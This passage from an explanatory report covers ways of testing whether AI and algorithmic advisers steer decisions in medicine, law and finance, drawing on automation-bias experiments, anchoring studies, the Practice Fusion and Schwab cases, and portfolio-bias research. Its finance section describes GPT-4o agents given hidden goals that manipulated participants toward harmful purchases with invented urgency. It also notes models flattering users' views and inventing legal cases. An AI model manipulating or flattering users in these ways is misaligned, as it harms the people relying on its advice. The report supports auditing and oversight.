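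The paper attributes the gap to automation bias, which is plausible, but the trial had no group working without AI and didn't record the doctors' initial diagnoses. It therefore can't show how many doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the AI, and how many never had one and only missed out on the correct advice that the control group received. The trial was also small, and advice that is wrong in half of all cases is far worse than most hospitals would tolerate.

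Experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and didn't come from a language model.

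Neither experiment shows steering, because the errors weren't chosen to favour a particular drug or treatment. But both suggest that a sponsor who could slant a hospital's AI could influence decisions without every doctor trusting it, since even experts who usually get the answer right often follow a wrong suggestion.

### Systematic errors and warnings

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) comes closest of these studies to testing steering, because its simulated AI always erred in the same way. Participants decided whether tissue samples showed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI was right about 50 of 60 samples and wrong about all ten samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Which colour indicated the disease varied between participants, so the AI's errors were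 all false alarms for some and all missed cases for others. Afterwards everyone classified 25 more samples without help.

The first experiment had 175 university students. Some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. In the second half of the assisted task, students who had read that 20% were wrong made fewer errors on the misleading samples than those who had read nothing about accuracy.

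The paper's abstract concludes that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. The first experiment doesn't support this well, because the two framings produced almost the same results at that stage (p = 0.997). The groups also didn't differ significantly once the AI was gone. Students who had read nothing gave the best estimate of the AI's error rate, 22% against a true figure of 17%, but still followed its bad advice the most. Students can't tell from an overall error rate which cases the errors affect, so warning them about the specific problem samples might have worked better.

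In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about AI errors and biases made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias. The third, with 243 people, added a group that never had AI help. The warning gave some protection, but people with AI support still made more errors than people without it. How far people followed the AI did not differ significantly between false alarms and missed cases, which suggests that people can be steered in either direction.

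This is good evidence that a consistently slanted system can shift people's decisions, though the task was a simple one with colours and no real patients, and participants in the first experiment were only about 18. The result also resembles that of the book-buying experiment, in which labelling sponsored titles left most of the promotion's effect in place. A hospital shouldn't assume that an on-screen warning will solve the problem.

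### A friendly tone

Advice can also gain trust through its style. Researchers at the University of Georgia and Pennsylvania State University told 477 American adults that they were testing a new health assistant called Aida. Everyone actually saw the same prepared conversation, which contained false health claims. In one version, Aida made small talk, remembered earlier details and appeared to type its answers, while a plainer version had none of these features. The Russian newspaper Век describes the study in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026).

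The chatty version made Aida seem less cold and mechanical, but not more accurate or objective. People who found Aida less cold and mechanical trusted its answers more, including the false ones. Because the researchers didn't assign those impressions at random, the link between warmth and trust is less certain than the effect of style on warmth.

The experiment also varied whether people could check the claims. A "verify" button that didn't work had almost no effect on trust. People who checked found the information much less credible, but only 61 of the 122 who had the choice did so.

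So tone can make errors more believable, and this presentation effect could be used to steer people. The experiment measured trust and not what people did about their health, so it doesn't show steering itself. In the Google DeepMind study, conversations about health changed some opinions but had no clear effect on behaviour.

### A hospital's test

A hospital about to install an assistant that summarises patients' records and suggests treatments can learn more about it than an outside tester can, because the hospital has doctors, prescribing records and a contract with the supplier.

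The most useful decisions to sample have at least two reasonable options, one of which earns money for the supplier, a sponsor or the hospital. Examples are a branded or generic blood thinner, an extended-release or ordinary opioid, and a scan now or a check-up in a month. The hospital should also include similar decisions in which nobody gains. If the assistant shifts those choices just as much, payment is probably not the cause. An independent panel should decide the right answers beforehand, taking into account that missing a serious illness can be far worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

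Each doctor writes down a choice before reading the assistant's suggestion, then makes a final decision. This shows which correct answers the AI led doctors to abandon, which the trial in Pakistan did not show.

Say that doctors change their minds in 60 of 600 cases, 44 times towards a sponsor's drug and 16 times away from it. McNemar's statistic is (44 − 16)² / 60 = 13.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Good advice could still explain it, as most changes in the study of medical licensing questions were improvements. The panel therefore looks at the changes without knowing who sponsors what. If it finds that 30 of the changes towards the drug were harmful, compared with 6 of those away from it, the hospital has a serious problem. (It would also need to allow for doctors who contributed several cases.)

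Writing down an answer may make doctors more reluctant to abandon it. The hospital should therefore show a second, randomly chosen group the assistant's suggestion straight away, as would normally happen, and compare the two groups' final decisions.

**Paired wordings of risk.** Doctors read about the same invented patient, with the risks described either in the assistant's usual wording or in a neutral version. A phrase such as "This drug halves the risk of a stroke" is hard to test fairly because it could mean a fall from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The neutral version has to state the risk with and without the drug, so doctors who read it know more. A difference in choices between the two groups would then show that the assistant's answer leaves out something important, which is also worth knowing.

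Few hospitals have enough doctors for a precise result. With 150 doctors per wording and one answer each, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more. Several hospitals using the same software could pool their results.

**Prescribing before and after an update.** Software updates happen on known dates, so a hospital can compare prescribing before and after them. It should switch on a new version in some clinics before others, ideally in random order, and compare the changes in the two groups. If prescriptions of a drug rise from 10 to 13 per 1,000 visits in clinics with the update and fall from 10 to 9 in the rest, the update's estimated effect is 3 − (−1) = 4 prescriptions per 1,000 visits.

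A simple before-and-after comparison would have given 3. A study of Practice Fusion would have had the same problem, because the CDC guideline came out less than four months before the alerts went live. If the guideline was reducing opioid prescriptions, it could have hidden some of the alerts' effect.

The choice of measure matters too. Practice Fusion showed Purdue charts of the split between extended-release and immediate-release opioid prescriptions. The extended-release share can rise just because doctors prescribe fewer immediate-release opioids, so the hospital should also count prescriptions per visit. It should include all visits, not only those in which an alert appeared, because an alert that asks doctors to record pain changes which patients are recorded as having it.

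**Funding.** Before signing, the hospital should ask who paid for each alert or instruction, chose the guidelines it relies on, decided which patients would trigger it and wrote the text. In the Practice Fusion case, the government alleged that drug companies were involved in all of these. The hospital should also ask whether the supplier has promised a sponsor any measurable result, because a promise to report "switches" from one drug to another is better evidence of the purpose than a statement about following guidelines.

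The answers should go into the contract, along with a right to inspect old versions and interview staff. Without such access, even an overseer required by prosecutors can have trouble. Prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had not given its independent overseer adequate access to information and witnesses. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the end of the dispute in 2022. The company denied breaking its agreement with prosecutors, but it paid a $200,000 fine and accepted an eleven-week extension.

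### What US rules require

The law used against Practice Fusion, the Anti-Kickback Statute, bans knowingly and wilfully taking payment for recommending a product that a federal health programme may pay for. It works well against secret sponsors, but it doesn't apply when a model favours a drug because of its training text, since nobody has paid for the recommendation.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that gives doctors recommendations without analysing medical images or signals, if the doctors can independently review the basis for the advice and needn't rely primarily on it. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify for this exemption. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated giving a single specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, as grounds for regulation, partly because of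 automation bias. A revision in January 2026 relaxed this for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate.

None of the exemption's conditions concerns who funded the software. Alerts like Practice Fusion's, which offered doctors a menu of treatments, could plausibly qualify. A language model's advice is harder to classify because a doctor can check the sources the model cites but not why it selected them.

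The government's voluntary certification of health-records software does address funding, but it once offered little protection against steering. The civil claims against Practice Fusion included allegations that it had obtained certificates dishonestly. Those allegations concerned exporting patients' records and using standard medical vocabularies, as the U.S. Department of Justice explains, not the neutrality of the company's alerts.

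A federal rule adopted in 2024 requires certified health IT products to let users see who developed and funded their decision support tools. For predictive tools, including many that use AI, it also requires information about training data, testing and fairness. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these "model card" requirements for AI, so a hospital should check which version is in force and ask for the same information in its contract. The rule covers only tools that the certified product's developer supplies, so it doesn't apply when a doctor opens a general chatbot in another window.

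## Detecting steering in legal decisions

Steering is harder to detect in law than in medicine. A hospital can ask a panel of doctors which treatment a patient needed. Asking a panel of judges which sentence a thief deserved is less useful, because they would probably disagree.

The difficulty affects judges and lawyers, who can check an AI answer against the law but whose decisions bind other people. It also affects people without a lawyer, who may ask an assistant whether to sue, accept a settlement or plead guilty, and who often can't tell what the answer leaves out.

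### No correct sentence to compare with

When candidates acting as judges sentenced the same offender for the same theft, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine, according to the University of Cambridge. Experienced German judges disagreed just as widely about a single rape case. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reports that their decisions ranged from acquittal to five and a half years in prison.

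One response is to treat the judges' average as the reference answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) does this while acknowledging that nobody knows the correct sentence. Every model it tested came closer to the average than the judges did, and it suggests from this that models can sentence more accurately. This is a weak kind of accuracy. Individual judges' quirks partly cancel out in an average, so a system that avoids extreme answers will tend to land near it. If all the judges are too harsh on one group, the average will be too.

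The choice of reference can also reverse the conclusion about a model's decisions. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on professional judges and students. Precedent strongly affected the decisions of the model and the students, but sympathy didn't. The professional judges were influenced by sympathy and not by precedent. GPT-4o therefore does poorly if the standard is agreement with the professionals, but better than they do if the standard is strict application of precedent.

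A tester can check an AI system's sentencing advice without knowing the right sentence by submitting matched files, identical except for one detail that shouldn't matter. If the answers differ, that detail is influencing the advice. The method can't show which answer is wrong, and it misses any slant that affects both equally, such as being too harsh on everyone.

### The dice experiment

Psychologists tested legal professionals with matched files long before anyone could test a language model this way. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), the researchers varied the prosecutor's demand, which they expected to act as an anchor.

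Practising judges and prosecutors, with an average of 13 years' experience, read the relevant law and a case file about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or about right, and then chose a sentence. Those who had seen the higher number gave longer sentences.

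Some participants might not have believed that the number was random, so in the next study they rolled dice to produce it themselves. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the demand was again three or nine months. These participants were junior lawyers with some courtroom experience, not judges. Afterwards, 79% said that the number was irrelevant to their decision, but their sentences were still longer when the number was higher.

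Another study in the series suggests why. Participants sorted words into incriminating and exculpatory arguments, and recognised the incriminating ones faster after rolling a high number. A high demand seems to bring to mind the facts that would justify it, so a lawyer may sincerely believe that the evidence supports the longer sentence.

Englich reports that experienced judges were as susceptible as inexperienced ones but more confident in their decisions. In a separate experiment, some participants read the defence's three strongest arguments and others its three weakest. They could tell which arguments were strong, but the sentences they gave depended on the prosecutor's number, not on the quality of the arguments.

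The experiments used hypothetical cases. In real court files, sentences also track prosecutors' demands, but prosecutors presumably ask for more in worse cases, so the files can't separate the effect of anchoring from that of severity. The experiments give good reason to expect that a number from an AI system would move a judge's sentence towards it, even if the judge thought the number worthless, but they don't measure how large that effect would be.

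### Bail recommendations in Wisconsin

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured how an algorithm influenced real decisions. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise or to require a deposit, called cash bail. The algorithm consists of two formulas, neither of which is a language model. The first, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. The second turns these scores into a recommendation.

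Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, which randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation.

Scoring the decisions is difficult because when a judge imposes bail, nobody can learn what the person would have done if released without it. Randomisation gets around this because the share of people who would have stayed out of trouble should be about the same in both groups. Suppose that 60% of one group are released without bail and stay out of trouble, compared with 58% of the other. The judge must then have imposed unnecessary bail on about 2 percentage points more of the second group. Nobody knows the total number of unnecessary bail orders, but the difference between the groups is enough to show whether the recommendations helped.

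Seeing the AI recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's error rate, although it changed some decisions. The percentages below come from counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues report.

| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
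| Cash bail when the PSA recommended release | 14.9% | 11.4% |

Agreement between the judge and the PSA rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10. The judge imposed bail more often when the PSA recommended it and less often when it didn't, so the overall share of cases with bail hardly changed. The PSA influenced decisions without clearly making them harsher overall. This is a little surprising, because the PSA recommended bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in only 25% without the PSA.

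The average decision can stay the same while decisions for different groups shift in opposite directions. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found suggestive evidence that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. If the complete data show the same pattern, the PSA steers decisions within each group even though it has little effect overall.

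Following the PSA automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed. So would following Llama 3, an open language model that Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same facts. Whether the judge did better overall depends on how bad an unnecessary bail order is compared with releasing someone who then misses court or commits a violent crime. For missed court dates, the judge clearly did better than the PSA if an unnecessary order was at least 1.63 times as bad as such a release. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below those thresholds, the data couldn't settle the question.

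The results are interim and cover about 40% of the trial's cases. They also cover only one judge's decisions, as Harvard's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) points out. Another judge might defer more. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on a second trial of the PSA, in Utah, which could help show how far the Wisconsin findings generalise.

Some accounts claim that risk scores have a much stronger influence. An article by the AI ethics researcher Seema Chokshi, on the website of Singapore Management University (SMU), claims that in 2013 an American judge doubled a recommended one-year sentence "solely" because of a score. That claim needs to be checked against the record of the sentencing hearing, which would show what other reasons the judge gave. Even the record might not settle the question, because a judge who cites a score may have chosen the same sentence without it. People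 can also be influenced by a number they dismiss, as the junior lawyers who threw dice were when they followed a number that most of them called irrelevant.

### Language models that help judges

Courts have begun to use assistants that produce prose as well as scores. In an essay published by the legal software company Thomson Reuters, the judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) argues that every ruling contains many small, invisible judgements about framing, anchoring and assumptions, and warns that poorly designed AI can bury them. For example, a judge who reads only a summary of the evidence might not know which facts the assistant put first.

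*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment so far, which randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law, and the third took the general course without JudgeGPT. The paper estimates that a district with the median exposure to judges in the first group resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with no exposure, an increase equal to 6.3% of the average district's yearly total. Appeals fell slightly and the quality of written opinions rose slightly.

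The results on speed are encouraging, but appeals are a poor test for steering. A tenant who loses because of a slanted summary may not know there are grounds for an appeal, or may be unable to afford one. Mehmood and colleagues also looked for changes in religious and gender bias in the judges' language and found little evidence of any. Researchers could use the same design to test for steering more directly by comparing how often landlords, employers or prosecutors won before judges with and without the assistant.

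Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested whether machine assistance made 206 law students more efficient. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) used short invented cases to check whether models favour virtuous victims or are swayed by prestige, but did not examine the models' effect on a judge. Neither experiment directly tests whether a language model's advice steers a legal decision towards one side.

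### Measuring the pull of a demand

A tester can start with the assistant's own suggestions. Suppose 60 invented files describe disputes over faulty building work. The tester submits each file twice, in separate conversations, and asks what settlement would be reasonable. The two versions differ only in the claimant's opening demand, which is €80,000 in one and €20,000 in the other. On average, the suggested settlement is €9,000 higher after the larger demand.

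The anchoring index expresses this as a share of the difference between the demands:

anchoring index = (average suggestion after the high demand − average suggestion after the low demand) / (high demand − low demand)

The index here is 9,000 / 60,000 = 0.15. An index of 0 would mean the demand made no difference, and an index of 1 would mean the suggestion rose by a euro for every extra euro demanded. If the 60 differences have a standard deviation of €12,000, the 95% interval for their average is about €5,900 to €12,100, which gives an interval of about 0.10 to 0.20 for the index.

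Real judges have had a higher index on a different task. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which judges considered a prison sentence demanded by a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered 12 months, which is an index of about 0.36. An assistant with an index of 0.15 might therefore be less susceptible than the people it advises, though sentences and settlements may not be comparable.

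A third version of each file, with no demand, shows which demand changes the suggestion more. Suppose the average suggestion is €14,000 without a demand, €21,000 after the high one and €12,000 after the low one. The high demand then raises the suggestion by €7,000 and the low one lowers it by €2,000, so claimants who ask for a lot gain the most.

The result can also depend on how the tester sets up the experiment. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) computed an anchoring index for 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question, anchor and rule for handling outliers, to show that reasonable choices can lead to different conclusions. The tester should fix these choices before seeing any results. As in other tests, the tester should also run some files again unchanged.

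### When a demand is information

A demand can be evidence, so an index above zero doesn't necessarily indicate a fault. A claimant who asks for €80,000 may have suffered losses not fully described in the file, and a lawyer who signs the demand has presumably judged it defensible. A demand can also limit the sensible outcome, since nobody should advise a builder to pay €25,000 to someone asking for €20,000. To reduce these effects, the tester should list all the losses in the file and choose disputes in which the evidence supports well under €20,000.

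The tester can then check the remaining effect with an irrelevant number. Each file now contains the same demand, plus a note that a computer randomly drew the number 80,000 or 20,000. If the index is now 0.12, most of the original 0.15 is probably anchoring. If it is 0.01, the assistant is responding to the fact that somebody made a demand, which may be reasonable.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) makes a similar comparison for factual estimates. It calculates one index for irrelevant numbers and another for numbers presented as informative, then subtracts the first from the second. Its index uses logarithms:

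log anchoring index = ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

For suggestions of €21,000 and €12,000, this gives ln(1.75) / ln(4) = 0.40. The same answers score 0.15 on the ordinary index, so anyone reporting a score has to state which index they used. The logarithmic version is better when the files vary greatly in value, because it compares proportions instead of differences in euros.

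The difference between the two indices shows whether a system treats a number differently because of its apparent source, but not whether the system's answer is right. A system that can answer correctly without the numbers may reasonably ignore both.

A test can also miss an influence if the model already knows the test. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) placed the sentence "Two dice were tossed, and their sum was", followed by a number, before a shoplifting case, and collected 500 responses for each total from 2 to 12. That is enough for a precise result, but a model may have read about the original dice experiment and learned to ignore the dice, while still being influenced by a number in a solicitor's letter. A tester should use new wording and put the irrelevant number somewhere more ordinary, such as an invoice for an unrelated job.

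### Invented cases and one-sided ones

Lawyers also ask assistants for past cases that support an argument, and a language model can invent them. A database search will show whether a cited case exists and whether the court and date are right, but someone has to read the case to check that it supports the argument. In Pakistan, training in how to use JudgeGPT led users to ask fewer open-ended legal questions, which Mehmood and colleagues consider more likely to produce invented material.

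An answer can be one-sided even if every case in it is real and accurately described, because it may leave out the cases that point the other way. Searching for the cited cases won't detect this, so the tester has to ask on behalf of each party and compare the answers.

Suppose a tenant and a landlord disagree about a deposit. Before the test, a panel of lawyers lists ten leading cases, five that help tenants and five that help landlords. The tester asks "What are my chances?" once as the tenant and once as the landlord, and the assistant cites five cases each time.

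| Pattern | Cases cited to the tenant | Cases cited to the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly balanced | 3 for tenants, 2 for landlords | 2 for tenants, 3 for landlords |
| Favours whoever asks | 5 for tenants, 0 for landlords | 0 for tenants, 5 for landlords |
| Favours landlords | 1 for tenants, 4 for landlords | 1 for tenants, 4 for landlords |

A tester who asked only as the landlord would find it hard to tell the last two patterns apart. A single dispute is weak evidence, so the tester needs to repeat the comparison across many disputes. The question should be neutral, because a lawyer who asks for the best arguments for a client wants a one-sided answer.

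The same method can show whether invented cases favour the person asking. If 34 of 40 invented cases help the asker and 6 help the opponent, McNemar's statistic is (34 − 6)² / 40 = 19.6, far more than chance would normally produce. Counting invented cases in court filings wouldn't work, because lawyers cite cases that help their clients. The invented cases in their filings would mostly favour the asker even if the assistant invented as many for each side.

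None of the legal experiments above measures whether such errors favour the asker. The best reason to suspect that they do is that, outside law, models often shift their answers towards a view the user has expressed. This makes a similar bias plausible in legal answers, but doesn't show how common it is.

### People without a lawyer

An assistant that favours whoever asks can harm both sides of a dispute. Suppose a claim is worth €10,000, each side has an even chance of winning, and a trial would cost each of them €1,500. On average, the claimant would gain €5,000 − €1,500 = €3,500 from a trial, and the defendant would lose €5,000 + €1,500 = €6,500. Any settlement between those amounts is better for both than a trial.

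Now suppose the assistant tells each side it has a 70% chance of winning. The claimant expects 7,000 − 1,500 = €5,500 and refuses to settle for less. The defendant expects to lose 3,000 + 1,500 = €4,500 and refuses to pay more. They go to court and waste €3,000 between them. A test that only counted errors in favour of claimants and errors in favour of defendants would find no bias, because the two errors cancel out.

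Anchoring is more likely to favour one side. People without a lawyer often consult an assistant because they have received a letter containing a number the other party chose. An analysis of legal anchoring quoted by Palo Alto University found that a high but not absurd demand gives a solid advantage to the party that starts proceedings, and that a counter-demand removes little of that advantage. But the order of the demands may matter. Englich reports an experiment in which the prosecutor's number had no anchoring effect when the defence's demand came first.

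A tester can check whether an assistant behaves similarly by giving it the facts and asking for a reasonable range before showing it the demand letter. If the assistant suggests lower payments to the claimant this way than when it sees the letter first, users facing a demand could also ask for a range before sharing the letter. This wouldn't help if the assistant changed its answer as soon as it saw the letter, so the tester should record its answers from before and after.

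Outcomes are a poor guide to whether the advice was good. Someone who settles never learns what a court would have awarded, and a defendant who pleads guilty never learns whether a jury would have acquitted. The people who went to trial probably had different cases. A randomised experiment with invented disputes avoids this problem. Half the participants read the assistant's answer to their own side, and the other half read its answers to both sides. Everyone then decides whether to accept the same offer. If those who read only their own side's answer reject it much more often, the assistant's choice of what to tell each party is affecting whether they settle.

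## Detecting steering in financial advice

Investments, unlike settled lawsuits, leave records of what they cost the client and earned the adviser. A tester who can see both figures can measure steering in money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, relied partly on the company's own calculations in its 2022 case against the brokerage Charles Schwab.

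### Schwab's cash allocations

Schwab Intelligent Portfolios is a robo-adviser, software that chooses a mix of investments for each client and keeps the mix steady. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Brings Robo-Adviser Case Against Charles Schwab for Misleading Clients* (2022) explains that Schwab, unlike most of its rivals, charged no advisory fee but required clients to hold a set share of their money in cash. Between March 2015 and November 2018, that share ranged from 6% to 29.4%, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022).

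Schwab made money from its robo-adviser clients' cash. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients About Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) describes how the company moved the cash to an affiliated bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned on the loans and the interest it paid clients.

Schwab told clients in its official disclosures that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. It also advertised "no hidden fees", as ThinkAdvisor (2022) reports. The SEC found that Schwab had set the amount for business reasons and to make up for not charging an advisory fee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022). Schwab's internal analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk.

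Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay about $187 million to the clients affected. A law firm's note on JD Supra breaks this down into $45.9 million of profits, $5.6 million of interest and a $135 million penalty. Schwab neither admitted nor denied the findings. In a statement quoted in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million*, the company defended holding cash as part of a sound investment strategy and said it had dealt with the problems years earlier.

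### From a poor allocation to steering

Advice to hold a lot of cash can be good. Someone who plans to buy a house next year might want far more than 29.4% in cash. If Schwab's analysts had sincerely overestimated how much cash their clients needed, the result would have been a systematic error, even though the company profited from it.

The SEC's findings rule out that explanation. It found that Schwab chose the amount of cash partly to earn income from it, had analyses showing the likely cost to clients, and told clients that an investment method had produced the figure. The promise of no hidden fees made this worse, because people compare advisers by their fees. A client might have turned down a rival that charged 0.25% a year for a service whose cash holdings cost them more. On these findings, the allocations were designed steering. The software set the cash share itself, so the decision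 Schwab influenced was whether clients signed up and stayed.

A client could see the cash on a statement and compare it with a rival's portfolio, but couldn't see why Schwab had chosen that amount. ThinkAdvisor reports that six days before the SEC settlement, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action accusing Schwab of breaching its duty to clients by keeping too much of their money in cash. Courts can dismiss cases on procedural grounds, so the dismissal doesn't establish that the allocations were sound. The SEC had Schwab's internal analyses, which are much stronger evidence than a high cash percentage on a statement.

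Like the opioid alerts, the Schwab case involved no language model, so it doesn't show how often chatbots steer people. Schwab's steering was also easier to document than a chatbot's would be, because the share of each portfolio held in cash was a fixed number. A chatbot can give each client a different portfolio and a different reason for it.

### What half a percentage point costs

Suppose a portfolio earns 6% a year, and an adviser moves a tenth of it into cash that earns 1%. The overall return falls to 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 1% = 5.5%. Over 20 years, $100,000 grows to

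$100,000 × 1.06²⁰ ≈ $320,700 at 6%

$100,000 × 1.055²⁰ ≈ $291,800 at 5.5%

The client ends up with about $28,900, or 9%, less than they would have had. A fund that charges half a percentage point more than an equivalent one has nearly the same effect. The comparison assumes steady returns and equal risk. If the cash also made the portfolio safer, the client would have given up part of that money in exchange for lower risk.

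No single answer from such an adviser would look wrong. The lean costs $500 in the first year, when ordinary movements in share prices could easily change the portfolio's value by $10,000. Past returns are also a poor way to detect it. If the yearly gap between the two portfolios had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, it would take about (1.96 × 2 / 0.5)² ≈ 61 years to distinguish an average shortfall of half a point from chance. A tester should therefore check fees and holdings, which are visible on the first day.

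### Chatbots with a hidden goal

An assistant with a hidden goal can change what people want to buy. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 233 people and asked 116 of them to consider three hypothetical purchases: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and a website for buying clothes. For each, participants read about a buyer's needs and budget and rated four unbranded options. One option met the buyer's needs within the budget. The others were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, an over-budget product with unnecessary features, and a product with a low starting price and a subscription that would exceed the budget over time.

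Participants then talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated the options again. A neutral agent had instructions to help the user. A manipulative agent had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the best one. A third agent had the same goal and a list of tactics, such as inventing urgency and drawing attention away from drawbacks. All three had the participant's personality test scores.

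| Agent | Shifted to a harmful option | Shifted towards the best option | Participants who mentioned signs of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 13.2% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 28.9% |

In a separate task about emotional problems, harmful shifts rose from 12.8% with the neutral agent to about 42% with either manipulative one.

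The table comes from the detailed results of an earlier version of the paper. That version's abstract gives a higher rate of harmful shifts for the neutral agent, 35.8%. The version revised in December 2025 reports the financial effects as odds ratios of 5.24 for the hidden goal alone and 7.96 with tactics, and describes the findings as preliminary. An odds ratio can be much larger than the corresponding ratio of probabilities. In the table, a harmful shift is about twice as likely with a hidden goal as with the neutral agent, but its odds are about four times as high. The paper still appears to be a preprint.

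A "harmful shift" also includes moving from one bad option to another, so 61.4% isn't the share of people who gave up a good choice, and nobody spent any money. The difference between the groups is still large, and it remained clear in an analysis that accounted for each person giving several answers. In the table, adding the list of tactics made little difference, which suggests that checking the system prompt for manipulative techniques could miss the goal, which is the more important instruction.

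In those shopping decisions, the best option depended on a description of someone else's needs. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports a cleaner test, in which participants chose between two virtual index funds. One fund strictly dominated the other, so no taste for risk could justify choosing the worse one. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, while a chatbot promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points.

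The chatbot's influence was just as strong when participants learned that a bank provided it and had an interest in their choice. This result agrees with the book-buying experiment, and it matters because financial law relies heavily on disclosure. People paid to promote a fund also steered participants towards it, but significantly less than the chatbot did. Real funds seldom differ as clearly as those in the experiment, though. Investors might resist more when they know one of the products, or less when neither is obviously worse.

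DeepMind's study also found its largest effects in finance. In all three experiments, the systems had instructions to influence people, so the results don't show how ordinary assistants behave.

### Portfolios without a sponsor

In *Biased echoes* (2025), Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini for advice on investing $10,000, without adding a sponsor. They varied the investor's age (15, 30 or 50) and willingness to take risks, and repeated each combination ten times, which produced 270 portfolios. They compared these with a Vanguard fund that holds shares from around the world in proportion to their market value.

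| Measure | Recommended portfolios | World index fund |
|---|---|---|
| US companies' share of the stocks | Over 93% | 59% |
| Share in the three most heavily traded stocks of the previous three months | Up to 27.9% | 9% |
| Share in single stocks or actively managed funds | Over 51% | 0% |

The recommended portfolios also had higher fees and held more technology and consumer stocks. About 95% of the answers included a disclaimer, such as a reminder to do one's own research.

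It is harder to say whether the advice was bad. Winder and colleagues compared results over the following 18 months using the Sharpe ratio, which measures the return earned for each unit of risk:

Sharpe ratio = (portfolio return − return on a safe asset) / volatility

Only Copilot did significantly worse than the world fund. Winder and colleagues point out that technology shares did well in that period, so the other two models' results may have been due to luck. A portfolio concentrated in one country and one industry can go many years without a serious loss and then have a very large one.

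One weakness of the study is its benchmark, a fund made up entirely of shares. Such a fund is a reasonable standard for diversification, but it would be poor advice for a cautious 50-year-old who needs the money soon. When investors didn't want to take risks, Copilot put over 46% of their money into government bond funds and similar investments. The study counts this as excessive concentration in one sector, although many advisers would call it prudent.

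The models were already old at publication. The version of ChatGPT tested used GPT-3.5. A repeat with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are also old now, produced 90 portfolios with the same general faults and even more concentration in the favoured sectors.

Asking for better advice helped only partly. When the investor said they didn't want to pay management fees, ChatGPT's recommendations were not clearly cheaper. A broader request to avoid poor diversification, concentrated risks and active management removed the excess in heavily traded stocks, but US companies still made up about 80% of the holdings.

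Newer work describes similar biases. CFA Institute (2026), a professional body for investment managers, notes that analysts and journalists write far more about large companies and technology firms than about others. It cites research by Choi and colleagues in which models' price forecasts and buy or sell recommendations varied systematically with a company's size and sector. A model built for finance isn't necessarily safer. Zhou, Ni and colleagues tested 23 models in *Are LLMs Rational Investors?* and found more pronounced financial biases in those specialised for finance.

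### Who gains from the lean

An AI's advice could favour technology shares because of the provider's business interests, the training text or the client's own question, and each possible cause needs a different test.

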